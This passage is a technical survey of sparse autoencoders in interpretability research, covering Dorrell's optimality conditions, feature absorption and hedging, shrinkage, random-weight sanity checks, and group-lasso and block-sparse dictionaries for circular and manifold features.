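The disagreement about which latents are atomic is more substantial. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* treats the latents of wide SAEs as mixtures of more basic directions, which resemble the latents of narrow SAEs. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of narrow SAEs as mixtures of latents from the widest SAE. For instance, they decompose a narrow latent for "transform" into wide latents for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. In both cases, the choice of reference dictionary determines which latents look basic. If d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, then d₂ is also a combination of d₁ and d₃, though with a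 negative coefficient on d₁.

Peng and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on this choice. If latents for related features are mixtures with a common parent, their atoms should overlap, and the overlap should shrink once the SAE represents the parent separately. Among Gemini atoms for texts with different beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. But k also doubled between these two SAEs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

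Sparsity could also reconcile the two accounts. When k is small, training favors combining "blue" and "square" into one latent, and extra width gives the SAE room to do so. This incentive goes away when k matches the data. To test this explanation, researchers could train SAEs on the same activations with several widths, values of k and seeds, and measure agreement separately for common and rare latents. If composites disappear as k increases at a fixed width, they come from the sparsity setting. If they persist and recur across seeds, researchers could then use the intervention described earlier to test whether the network itself responds to the combination as a separate feature.

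## What an optimal dictionary does when the assumptions fail

The uniqueness theorems assume that a sparse dictionary generated the activations and that its atoms occur in varied combinations. A language model's activations may satisfy neither assumption, but training an SAE on them still produces a dictionary. Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary don't depend on either assumption, so they can explain oddities of trained SAEs that may not reflect anything in the network.

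### How two latents must be related

Dorrell studies the L1 objective with nonnegative coefficients, atoms of length 1 and a bias vector b. The weight of the penalty is 2λ, so the loss is the average over all activations of

‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

The analysis puts no restriction on the encoder, so it describes an SAE whose codes are as good as a search could make them.

At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary and codes can lower the loss. Let latents i and j have atoms dᵢ and dⱼ at an angle θ, and let z̄ⱼ be the average of latent j's coefficient zⱼ. Subtracting εzⱼ from latent i's coefficient on every input, for a small number ε, and adding εdᵢ to atom j leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The average coefficient of latent i falls by εz̄ⱼ. Atom j grows longer by about ε cos θ, and scaling it back to length 1 raises latent j's average coefficient by about ε cos θ z̄ⱼ. The sum of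 the two average coefficients therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ)z̄ⱼ, which lowers the loss unless the two atoms coincide.

However, if latent j is active on an input where latent i is off, the subtraction would make latent i negative there. To prevent this, one can raise latent i on all inputs by εM, where M is the largest coefficient that latent j reaches while latent i is off, and let the bias absorb the constant. The change then lowers the loss unless

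M ≥ (1 − cos θ) z̄ⱼ

The opposite change, adding a little of latent j to latent i, gives a second bound. The smallest coefficient of latent j when latent i is off must be at most (1 − cos θ)z̄ⱼ.

Dorrell's general condition covers changes that involve any number of latents at once. For every input on which latent i is off, divide each latent's coefficient by that latent's average, and call the resulting vector u. The condition is

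(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₘ) ∈ convex hull of {u : zᵢ = 0}

The cosines between atom i and all other atoms must correspond to a weighted average of the other latents' activations when latent i is off.

The condition depends more on the range of the latents than on their correlation. If latent j has a coefficient of 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1, and (1 − cos θ)z̄ⱼ is at most 0.2, even for opposite atoms. A single input on which latent j is active without latent i therefore satisfies the first bound, and a single input on which both are off satisfies the second. Latents for French and legal text could be very highly correlated and still be stable. Latents for mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are also stable if their atoms are orthogonal and some inputs belong to no category.

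A hierarchy fails the test. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is, then M = 0, and the condition holds only if the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary must therefore turn the hierarchy into exclusive categories. It can split "dog" into breeds, or it can keep the "dog" latent inactive on labradors, which is called feature absorption. Neither outcome is evidence that the network lacks a general representation of dogs.

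### The condition as a test of real SAEs

Dorrell tested a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 Small using text from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition. Sets of up to 100 latents also satisfied it.

The same SAE failed on more distant data. Activations from layer 6 produced 22 pairs that violated the condition, and those from layer 4 produced 146. English Wikipedia caused no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it activates so often that a latent for "as" or "like" never activates without it, so the two form a hierarchy there that does not exist in the training data.

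A violation of the pairwise condition is clear evidence that the dictionary is not optimal for the new data, but finding no violations is much weaker evidence that it is optimal, because one token can be enough to satisfy the condition. Layers 7 and 9 had no violations, although the SAE left 30 and 25 percent of their variance unexplained, compared with 14 percent on layer 8. The number of violations can also exaggerate the extent of a problem. On layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations involved the same latent, which was active on every token near the start of a text. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and even an optimal dictionary may differ from the one the network uses.

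### Opposite atoms and one atom per ray

The pairs of nearly opposite atoms in trained SAEs also follow from the objective. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found latents for the language model Gemma 2 that were active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and formed such pairs. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative coefficients.

Dorrell explains this with data that vary along a line, so each input is a single number x. If λ is very small, the code reconstructs x almost exactly, and the total penalty is proportional to the sum of |x − b|, so the best bias b is the median. Usually there are points on both sides of the median, and nonnegative coefficients then require two latents with opposite atoms. At most half the inputs lie on each side, so neither latent needs to be active more than half the time, in line with Sun and colleagues' observation. An interpreter who labelled the two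 latents separately would count one variable as two features. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median, and one latent is enough because all the other inputs lie on one side.

In more dimensions, the best bias for a small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Suppose an activation differs from this bias by 3d₁ + 4d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal atoms. Their coefficients add up to 7, but the difference has length 5, so a single atom pointing from the bias to the activation needs a coefficient of only 5. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray from the bias that contains an activation more than λ away. In a test with 30 latents and data in the shape of a two-dimensional cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm.

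Activations of a language model rarely lie on a small number of rays, so the limit is close to one atom per activation. Widening the SAE will not by itself make feature splitting stop at some natural set of features. Dorrell gives a test for when it does stop. If no activation has a residual longer than λ, a locally optimal dictionary is also globally optimal, at any width.

This argument depends on the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE incurs no extra penalty for using two atoms instead of one, as long as k is large enough for both. Real SAEs are also far from the limit, since they train on many more activations than they have latents.

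### Shrinkage

In a simple case, one can calculate how far the L1 penalty pulls coefficients towards zero. If an atom matches an activation with strength a and no other atom overlaps with it, the best coefficient z minimises (a − z)² + 2λz, and so

z = max(a − λ, 0)

Soft thresholding shrinks every active coefficient by the same amount, λ, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their value. With λ = 2.32, a match of 50 shrinks by about 5 percent, a match of 5 shrinks by almost half, and a match of 2 becomes zero.

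Dorrell found this effect in the GPT-2 SAE. The SAE's training settings imply a median λ of 2.32, and the median amount of activation that active latents left unexplained along their own atoms was 2.38.

Activation functions such as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from the size of their coefficients. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU leaves an output unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As Hindupur and colleagues note, its training penalty is the number of active latents instead of the sum of their coefficients. With all three functions, the researcher still has to choose a width and a sparsity level, and a poor choice of either can corrupt the atoms.

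### Too few latents

A narrow dictionary has to leave some features out. In Dorrell's theory, a missing feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" has no latent and occurs only with "dog", an optimal "dog" atom includes part of the labrador direction, even if the two features' directions are orthogonal.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this effect in SAEs with a single latent. The artificial activations contained two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1. In one experiment, f₂ occurred only with f₁, in a fifth of the cases where f₁ occurred. The learned atom contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. This is close to the least-squares prediction, since the single direction that best fits these inputs contains 0.24 units of f₂ per unit of f₁.

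When the features were independent, the atom for f₁ was correct, but the bias contained 0.2 units of f₂, the probability that f₂ occurs. When f₂ was less common with f₁ than without it, the atom contained a negative amount of f₂. The bias helps explain this result. If the bias adds the average amount of f₂ to every input, it adds too much when f₁ is present, and the atom has to subtract the excess.

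A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. In that case, a mixed latent is also active when f₂ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Mixing adds no such activity in a strict hierarchy or with negative correlation.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the old atoms with those of a copy trained equally long without the new latents. If the old atoms had contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features have their own latents. The old atoms changed more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it appeared at every width tested, up to 65,536. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web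 pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to the HTML attribute used to link them.

Making an SAE narrower reduces feature absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, but worsens hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even with a latent for every feature, a dictionary's atoms mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give an example with two orthogonal features of strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur together on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. If only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary leaves out the second feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. Replacing the first atom with a mixture of the first and second features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 reduces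 the error to 0.154.

They also proved a more general result for orthogonal features and a TopK SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Suppose the dictionary is correct, but feature j's latent misses the top k on some inputs where the feature is present. Tilting an active atom i slightly towards feature j recovers part of the missing feature, which reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt. On other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to the square of the tilt. For a small enough tilt, the reduction exceeds the increase, so the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum.

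The theorem applies whenever some input has more than k active features, so setting k to the average number of active features does not rule out the tilt under a strict TopK rule. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the tilt, which may be small. The proof also omits the bias and always tilts atoms towards each other, so it cannot explain the negative mixtures found in the experiments with negatively correlated features.

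In the largest of these experiments, 50 features occurred in correlated combinations, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 5 active latents, every atom was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same sparsity. Comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which is a standard way to evaluate SAE designs, would have ranked the wrong dictionary higher.

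With 18 active latents, some atoms were mixtures but many were still correct. Errors from too many active latents were also easier to undo than errors from too few. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started with 2 did not fully recover.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, because atoms that contain a common feature overlap. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct sparsity. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Small classifiers that use a few latents to detect known concepts also worked best with about 200 active latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100, so their atoms may well be mixtures of features.

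The measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one, because the curve for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. The theoretical argument for the measure assumes the true features are orthogonal. If a network gives related features overlapping directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

### Structure where there is none

A method that maximises sparsity can return sparse components even when the data contains none. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, describe this problem for independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for weighted sums of the measured channels whose values are distributed as far from a Gaussian as possible. If a recording has no more time points than channels, some weighting will generally give zero at every time point except one. The resulting spike is extremely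 sparse but reveals nothing about the source of the signal. Spikes also appear when the data is very noisy.

If slow fluctuations dominate the signal, neighbouring time points are similar, and the artefacts are smooth bumps instead of spikes. Särelä and Vigário demonstrated both kinds of artefact in artificial signals and in magnetic recordings of brain activity. They argue that bumps are the more serious problem because ICA cannot avoid them without further assumptions about the data.

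An atom used for only one activation corresponds to a spike. SAEs usually have far more activations than dimensions, but this is less reassuring for rare latents. In a training set of 500 million tokens, a latent active on one token in a million has only 500 examples, fewer than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

#### Networks with random weights

A different control keeps the text but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used that description to judge which tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between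 the trained and random networks. Reconstruction was often similar too.

In another control, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network, however, turns the word "dog" into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a "dog" latent that is easy to describe. Random weights can also preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. If x = Dz and the next layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but a different dictionary, WD. In small simulations, random networks even seemed to add sparse structure, since their outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than their inputs.

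However, latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. Heap and colleagues show that a high average interpretability score can come from the text alone, but because of this difference they don't conclude that SAEs miss what networks learn. The result also depends on the data and the model, since earlier work on chess-playing networks found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

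#### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, and training adjusts only its thresholds and the decoder.
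- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random atoms, which can move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

With 160 active latents, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79 percent, and the other two versions 58 and 60 percent. In BatchTopK SAEs, descriptions of latents predicted their activity with 0.90 accuracy after ordinary training and 0.88 in the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

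Another test measured how accurately the single best latent detected a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. With 225 active latents, accuracy was 0.70 for both the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder, and 0.65 for the frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for chance. With so many latents to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by accident.

Researchers tested whether swapping latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, those with frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62, and those with soft-frozen decoders up to 0.78.

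The soft-frozen version comes closest to ordinary training, but its atoms are not fully random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction orthogonal to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore give each atom a large learned component, although usually not one large enough to reach the cosine of 0.7 at which other studies count two atoms as a match. The result shows that the scores tolerate large errors in the atoms' directions, but not that random atoms are as good as learned ones. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

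All three versions trained at least one half of the SAE, either the encoder or the decoder. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the description and concept detection tests measure. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that the atoms are correct.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active on average. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. It did so even though many inputs had more than 20 active features, so the tilt that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso predict must have been small. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a third design recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered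 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test was hard because, by Wainwright's threshold, the lasso would need about 320 dimensions to find such codes reliably, even with the true dictionary. The problem may therefore be less severe in layers with thousands of dimensions, but the failures confirm that an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance even when almost all its atoms are wrong.

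## Group lasso: selecting whole blocks of directions

The SAEs described so far give each latent one direction, but some features need more. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each of which spans a plane. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced to statistics in 2006, selects such a plane, or a larger subspace, as a unit.

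### The penalty and its threshold

Divide the atoms into blocks that don't overlap. Let D_g be the atoms of block g and z_g their coefficients. The group lasso penalty is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of these coefficient vectors:

Ω(z) = Σ_g ‖z_g‖

The penalty acts like an L1 norm across blocks, so it sets most blocks to zero. Within an active block, it does not favor zeros. If every block has one atom, the penalty is the ordinary lasso. When blocks differ in size, Yuan and Lin multiply each block's length by the square root of its size, because a larger block reaches a greater length by chance.

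Suppose the atoms of a block are orthonormal and don't overlap with any other active block. Let u be the vector of their matches with the activation, and let 2θ be the weight of the penalty. The best coefficients are then

z_g = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) u

This rule, the block soft-threshold, shortens u by θ and keeps its direction. If u is shorter than θ, the whole block becomes zero. With θ = 1, it compares with the lasso as follows:

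| Matches u | Group lasso | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 1.4) | (3.84, 1.12) | (3.8, 0.4) |
| (0.9, 1.2) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0.2) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The difference matters for a circular feature, where the direction of u encodes the value. In the second row, the lasso turns the vector by 37 degrees, more than the 30 degrees between neighbouring months, while the group lasso leaves its direction unchanged. Both methods shrink the feature's strength.

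### Guarantees for known blocks

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, extended the coherence theorem to blocks. Let each block have r atoms, and let q blocks be active. The block coherence μ_B is the largest singular value of D_gᵀD_h, divided by r, for the pair of blocks where it is greatest. The sub-coherence ν is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms of the same block. The code is recoverable if

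qr < ½(1/μ_B + r − (r − 1)ν/μ_B)

Under this condition, two methods find it. One picks the exact code with the smallest group lasso penalty. The other, a block version of orthogonal matching pursuit, selects the best-matching block at each step.

When the atoms inside each block are orthonormal, ν is zero and the condition simplifies to

q < ½(1 + 1/c)

where c is the largest cosine between any direction in one block and any direction in another. This is the old coherence condition with blocks in place of atoms. To see how much it gains, divide 4,095 atoms in 768 dimensions into 1,365 blocks of three. No arrangement can bring c below about 0.056, so the theorem covers at most 9 blocks, or 27 active atoms, compared with 15 for single atoms. For random subspaces, c is about 0.22, and the theorem covers two blocks, or six atoms instead of three. Grouping roughly doubles the guarantee, but 13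 active blocks, which correspond to the 40 active atoms of the Pythia SAEs, remain out of reach.

The restricted isometry property also has a block version, which requires D to nearly preserve the length of codes with few active blocks. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008), by Eldar and Mishali, illustrates the gain with six atoms in four dimensions, divided into three blocks of two. The isometry constant is 0.866 for arbitrary pairs of atoms, but 0.289 for pairs that form a block. The vector (0, −1, 2, 0) is a combination of atoms 3 and 4, which form a block, and also of atoms 2 and 6, which belong to different blocks. Both codes use two atoms, but block sparsity favours the first because it uses only one block.

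Eldar and Mishali proved that minimising the group penalty finds the true code if the isometry constant for 2q blocks is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the activation contains noise of length at most ε, the error in the code is at most a constant multiple of ε. This bound is about 8.5ε when the isometry constant is 0.2.

Baraniuk, Cevher, Duarte and Hegde generalized these results in 2010 as model-based compressive sensing, which applies to any restricted list of supports. For a random dictionary, the number of dimensions needed for stable recovery grows with the number of active coefficients plus the logarithm of the number of permitted supports. This sum is 39 + 71 = 110 for 13 of the 1,365 blocks, compared with 39 + 218 = 257 for any 39 of the 4,095 atoms. Both figures omit the same constant factor, so the block structure reduces the number of dimensions needed by more than half.

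Grouping can also do harm if the groups don't fit the data. Huang and Zhang showed in the same year that the group lasso beats the lasso when all the active coefficients lie in a few groups and nearly fill them. If q of the G groups cover the active coefficients and contain n coefficients in total, the bound on the group lasso's squared error grows with n + q log G. The bound for the lasso grows with k log m, where k is the number of active coefficients and m is the total number of coefficients. When 39 active coefficients fill 13 blocks of three, n + q log G is 133 and k log m is 324. If the same 39 are scattered over 39 blocks, the group lasso has to estimate 117 coefficients, and n + q log G rises to 399, while k log m is still 324.

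### When nobody knows the blocks

All of these theorems assume that the division into blocks is known in advance. In classical applications it often is, as when a radio signal occupies a few frequency bands and the bands define the blocks. The blocks in a neural network's activations are not known, so an autoencoder has to learn them together with the dictionary, and the researcher chooses only their number and size. The assumption of known blocks is the premise of the classical theory that changes most, and none of the guarantees above shows that training will find the right blocks.

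Even when a block is correct, only the subspace spanned by its atoms is determined, because an invertible matrix M can mix those atoms without changing the number of active blocks. The group lasso penalty restricts M to rotations and reflections, which preserve length, but can't restrict it further. One training run might align the first atom of a "month" block with January and another with the middle of February. It would therefore be a mistake to label the atoms of a block one by one, as interpreters do with the latents of an SAE.

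Fel and colleagues use a block's length ‖z_g‖ to measure how strongly the feature is present. To describe the feature's position, they collect the block's contributions D_g z_g over many inputs and apply principal component analysis, which gives axes that don't depend on the learned basis.

A learned block can also combine unrelated features. If one block contains the directions for French text and for legal text, it can reconstruct any mixture of the two. When the two features often occur together, combining them reduces the number of active blocks. The block's length would then indicate only that at least one of them is present.

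### Why single directions fragment a circle

Suppose an SAE can use only one atom at a time, with a nonnegative coefficient, to represent a circular feature. Twelve evenly spaced atoms leave an error of up to 26 percent of the radius, because points on the circle can lie as far as 15 degrees from the nearest atom. Reducing the maximum error to 5 percent takes 63 atoms. Two orthogonal atoms reconstruct the whole circle exactly if both can be active at once and their coefficients can be negative.

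Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. Let a feature fill part of an r-dimensional subspace at distance t from the origin, and let at most k atoms be active for it, with k less than r. To reconstruct every point to within ε, the number of atoms N must satisfy

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((r − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active atom, halving the error doubles the number of atoms. For a four-dimensional feature, it multiplies the number by eight. Once k reaches r, a basis of r atoms is enough and the error is zero.

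This bound alone doesn't explain why SAEs split the months. It assumes that the feature takes every direction within some continuous region, but there are only twelve months. If the activations for each month all pointed in the same direction, one atom per month would be enough. An SAE with 40 active latents can also usually use two of them to represent the month.

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result holds even with no limit on the number of active latents. They use the loss ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ and start from a dictionary that contains an orthonormal basis of the feature's subspace. For a circle, the irrepresentable condition fails for an atom halfway between the two basis vectors, as it did for the French legal text atom, so adding that atom lowers the loss.

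They prove that adding any other direction in the subspace reduces the average loss if the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere and λ is less than t/√r. If the dictionary can keep growing, this incentive leads to Dorrell's limit of one atom per ray. The group lasso removes the incentive because its penalty is the same for every point on the circle.

The proof doesn't extend to TopK SAEs, and an experiment suggests they can avoid splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi built artificial activations from four features at a time, each with between 1 and 16 dimensions. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about two atoms per dimension, as expected for a basis with nonnegative coefficients. With 32 active latents, the number of atoms per 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and the variance explained within the feature's subspace fell from 93 to 47 percent. Four-dimensional features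 still used eight atoms. Splitting began only when there were too few active latents for the larger features.

SAEs trained on real networks represent a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface) with something between a basis and a separate atom for every point. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixture dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example in which temperatures form a curve. A latent labelled as cold weather is active at one end, and another labelled as extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are correct, but neither indicates that the latents belong to the same scale. One remedy is to keep the SAE and cluster its latents by how their activity depends on each other. Goodfire recovered several such shapes from Llama 3.1 8B this way.

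### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the autoencoder. Their encoder computes a vector of coefficients for each group and keeps the groups with the longest vectors. The loss also penalizes the sum of the singular values of D_gE_g, where E_g is the group's part of the encoder. This allows a group to use fewer dimensions than it has atoms.

Every global minimum of this loss provably assigns a feature to one group that spans exactly the right subspace. The proof covers data with a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere, and one active group. It doesn't show that the encoder will choose the right groups when several features are present at once, which is the normal case in a language model.

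The dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small had 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active, so 120 coefficients were in use. It was compared with three SAEs that had the same number of atoms and about 120 active latents. One was a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

| SAE | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Description accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
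| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| Subspace-aware | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The prediction score is 100 percent if GPT-2 predicts the next token as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0 if zeros replace the activations. The subspace-aware model falls short of 100 percent by 1.3 points and the others by at most 0.4, so its reconstructions worsen prediction at least three times as much. Its groups are also harder to describe, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

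Absorption measures how much other latents take over from a feature's main latents. One test uses the first letters of words, and the other uses ten families such as months, colours and countries. The family test treats each group as one unit but each SAE latent separately, so some of the group model's improvement may come from the larger unit. With groups of two atoms, its family absorption was 43.4 percent, close to the Matryoshka SAE's. The first-letter test scores individual coefficients for every model, but the group model's advantage on that test depends on the settings. With about 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK had slightly lower absorption, at 9.1 percent against the group model's 10.7.

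The strongest argument for the groups is that they preserve information about which member of a family is present. A simple classifier given up to six coefficients, selected for detecting a family, identified the member with 86.2 percent accuracy from the subspace-aware model and 68.9 percent from the best SAE. With up to 24 coefficients, the accuracies rose to 94.8 and 86.7 percent, narrowing the gap.

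On Mistral-7B, one group arranged the months in a complete ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi also changed the model's activations on prompts that it would normally complete with a month name. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 percent, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. The model evidently uses information in this subspace, but 40.9 percent is still high, so the group probably doesn't contain everything the model uses to predict a month.

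### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues apply the same principle mainly to vision models. They assume that an activation is a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes, each inside its own subspace. Selecting the shapes calls for sparsity, but locating the point on each shape doesn't. They test three designs, called block-sparse featurizers:

- The vanilla version learns the encoder and the dictionary freely and keeps the q blocks with the longest coefficient vectors.
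- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but its atoms are orthonormal within each block. Its encoder is the transpose of the dictionary, multiplied by one learned number.
- The group lasso version applies the block soft-threshold, with a learned θ for each block, and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss.

All three allow negative coefficients, because a ReLU would restrict each block to a cone inside its subspace.

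In the artificial test described earlier, single blocks recovered almost all of a feature's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered only about half. The test used 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each activation was the sum of four features, with no noise. This setup matches the assumptions of the block designs exactly, so the result shows that training can find blocks when they exist, but not that networks contain them.

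A rival method in the test treats each activation as coming from one of many regions, each with its own subspace. It explained only 0.38 of the variance, because a single region can't represent a sum of four features. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but added their contributions, the method explained 0.88 of the variance.

#### Counting the bits

On real activations, reconstruction error can't determine the right block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore calculate the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits for the choice of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

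Grouping atoms into blocks shortens the code mainly by reducing the bits needed to specify which atoms are active. Specifying which q of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, q) bits, or about 103 bits for 13 of 1,365 blocks of three atoms. Specifying any 39 of the same 4,095 atoms individually takes about 314 bits. Both codes have 39 coefficients, so the block code is about 211 bits shorter if the 13 blocks reconstruct the activation as well as the 39 individually chosen atoms do.

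To set the accuracy, Fel and colleagues degraded activations of the vision model DINOv3 until its performance suffered. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected as long as 80 percent of the variance remained, while depth estimation required about 90 percent. At the 80 percent level, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version needed the fewest with blocks of one to three, so in some settings single directions were as good as any. The number of bits changed little around these best sizes, and they trusted the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. They also kept the number of blocks fixed as block size grew, so larger blocks came with more atoms, and the bits needed to describe them are spread over the whole dataset.

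They then measured how many dimensions the blocks used. Their measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a block's coefficients vary along a single line, and equals the size of the block if they vary equally in all directions. The average stable rank stayed between two and four, even when 16 dimensions were available. A block that combines three unrelated one-dimensional features would give the same number, so this result doesn't establish that a typical visual concept is three-dimensional.

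#### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curves, each within a narrow range of orientations. An SAE trained on the same layer found more curve detectors, which filled most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges. Fel and colleagues found a single block of 16 dimensions that was active at every orientation.

As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. This loop can be separated into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. The second component is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some of the neurons respond to both. When everything but the first component of the input was replaced with noise of equal strength, the second and third each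 accounted for only 0.04 percent of the variance, so these components come from the network. Each component takes up two dimensions, so orientation, a single number, spreads over at least six, and a block of two atoms would have missed part of the loop.

Fel and colleagues call the many separate detectors an artefact of the SAE, but the network's own neurons divide up the orientations in the same way, so the division is also a fact about the network. Deciding which description is better would require an intervention that tests whether later layers respond to the block as a whole. The analysis of InceptionV1 doesn't include one. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues did set the contribution of a "pretzel" block to different values, which produced different kinds of pretzels.

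They doubt that the method suits language or video, where features may be hierarchical or change over time. The results for months and weekdays suggest that blocks do suit some features of language, but researchers already knew that these features were circular.

### Blocks that split

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the artificial test with the Grassmannian version in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 features, with four blocks active. On average, the best block explained 77 percent of a feature's variance. An SAE with the same number of parameters reached 36 percent, or up to 65 percent after its latents were clustered. When features occurred in correlated combinations, the clustered SAE dropped to 59 percent or less, while the block version stayed at 77 percent. This supports learning the groups during training instead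 of reconstructing them afterwards.

Some features split across blocks, which made the average lower than that of Fel and colleagues, who reported the best configuration from a sweep. A split nearly always involved two blocks, and different features split in different training runs. Each feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the design can represent all of them. Using 128 or 512 blocks didn't prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active every feature split.

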